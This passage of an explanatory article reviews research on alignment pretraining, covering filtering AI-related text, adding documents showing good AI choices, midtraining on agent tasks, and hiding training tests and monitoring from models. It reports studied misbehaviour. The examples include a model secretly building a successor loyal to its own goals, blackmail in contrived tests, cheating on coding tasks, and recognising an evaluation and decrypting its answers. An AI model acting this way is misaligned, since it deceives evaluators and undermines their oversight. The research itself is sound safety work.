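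*Alignment Pretraining*, mostly the work of the research group Geodesic, tested this second idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For one model, the researchers removed general discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Their word lists flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. They replaced the flagged text with repeated samples of the remaining text to keep the amount of training data the same.

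Two other models were trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. These included news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model must design its successor, and the bad option is to make the successor loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The researchers wrote the documents to match the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks.

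| Training text | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with AIs choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with AIs choosing well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples without filtering helped far more. Doing both helped about as much as adding the examples alone. The good examples also helped on the textbook scenarios, so the model had learned more than a set of answers.

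A model choosing at random would pick the worse action 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model did only slightly better than chance on the article scenarios, and the model trained on bad examples did about the same as chance. These figures are good evidence that the added documents taught a model to prefer the better action, but weaker evidence that ordinary text about AI had taught it to prefer the worse one.

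The advantage remained after post-training. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose badly in 34% of article scenarios, while the model trained on good examples did so in 9%. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one at this stage, much as training on 4chan had made toxicity easier to correct.

Developers may also not need to train a model from scratch. Without that instruction in the prompt, a model that saw good examples throughout its training made bad choices 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for a model that saw them only in a final billion tokens of extra training. The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

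*Alignment Pretraining* suggests why filtering had less effect than training on examples of good AI behavior. Those examples often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered model has seen almost no AIs making serious decisions. Similarly, in *Safety Pretraining*, rewriting harmful passages to explain the harm worked better than deleting them.

Deleting training data can also fail to remove a behaviour during fine-tuning. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted behaviours that Google's Gemini acquired from fine-tuning on another model's answers, including blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with a different model's removed the behaviour, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. The remaining examples must have carried the behaviour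 in some form that the researchers couldn't identify.

### Do the gains carry over to realistic tasks?

Choosing between two written options is very different from working as an agent with access to files and email. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of whether the effect extends to agents.

The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of the good-AI documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, one on the same number of bad-AI documents, and the third on neither. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. They left out safety training so that it couldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

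As expected, the version with good examples scored best on the scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining*, and the version with bad examples scored worst. All three versions scored much better than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller.

The pattern did not hold in the chat tests. The versions trained on good and bad examples did about equally well on all but two of them. The exceptions were a blackmail test, where the good examples led to better behaviour, and a test of concern for human well-being, where the bad ones did. Both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither. This suggests that training on documents about AI alignment helped, whichever choice the AI in the document made.

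The agent tests covered secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems. Averaged across these, the three versions showed no significant difference.

OpenAI calls the results preliminary, and they don't refute *Alignment Pretraining*. OpenAI's researchers added about 340 million tokens after pretraining, whereas the original models had received about 5.5 billion spread throughout pretraining. They also didn't test a filtered model, so the experiment can't show whether the effect of removing text about AI would have lasted better. But it shows that a large improvement on two-option questions can disappear on the tasks that matter most.

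In both studies, documents about AI safety might make a model better at recognising safety tests, and a model that recognises them may choose the approved answer without being any safer in use. OpenAI says its experiment did not control for this. One of the documents it used is a story about an AI that monitors code written by another AI, so training meant to improve a model's character also teaches it about oversight.

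### Hiding the tests themselves

Filtering can be much narrower than removing everything about AI. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cameron Tice, writing as Cam (2026), proposes that developers who pretrain a model that could be dangerous should leave out text describing the specific training tasks, tests and monitoring methods they use. The aim is to make it harder for the model to work out how its developers will grade or monitor it and adjust its behaviour to suit. *Alignment Pretraining*, on which Tice is first author, had already suggested that detailed discussions of chain-of-thought monitoring could help a model infer when someone is reading its reasoning.

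Cam says the case so far rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and that Geodesic is now running experiments. The proposal is plausible for details that a model couldn't easily guess, such as which files a monitor reads or what a particular grader rewards.

Removing descriptions of safety tests from the training data may not stop a model from realising that it is in a test, because test scenarios themselves contain clues. For example, an inbox might hold only six emails, one of which happens to reveal a secret. Filtering the training data leaves these clues in place, just as removing race from a loan application leaves proxies such as the applicant's postcode.

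A model with web access may not need to remember the test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was taking this test and decrypted the answers. Filtering the training data wouldn't remove material that a model can look up while it works. The developer would also have to restrict what the model can access during the test, which might make the test less realistic.

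Leaving a model with partial knowledge of testing could even make tests less accurate. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, behaviour in tests differed most from behaviour in real use when a model guessed the test's purpose wrongly. A filtered model might still recognise a test from its artificial setting but be worse at guessing its purpose. Filtering could then increase the difference it was meant to reduce, unless the model also became less likely to look for a hidden purpose.

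Removing sensitive knowledge could also weaken oversight, because a monitor that has never read about AIs hiding their abilities or tampering with records may not recognise either in another model's work. *Alignment Pretraining* acknowledges that its filtered model was probably ignorant of the considerations behind deceptive behaviour, but did not test it as a monitor.

A model that knew nothing about evaluations or oversight would probably also be less useful for safety research. GPT-6 Astra wrote the first draft of Cam's post from scattered notes and an outline, which would have been harder without that knowledge.

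As with virology, a developer could avoid much of this problem by training a second, unfiltered model for monitoring and research, or by confining the information to a removable part of one model. Cam mentions this kind of routing as an alternative to deleting the information.

The models from *Alignment Pretraining* are public, so other researchers could begin to measure how much filtering weakens a model's ability to detect deception. They could show the filtered and unfiltered models the same short records of AI agents at work, some honest and some deceptive, and compare the models' recall and false positive rates. Models of this size can't follow the long tasks that agents now do, so a small loss in this test would not rule out a larger one in a leading model.
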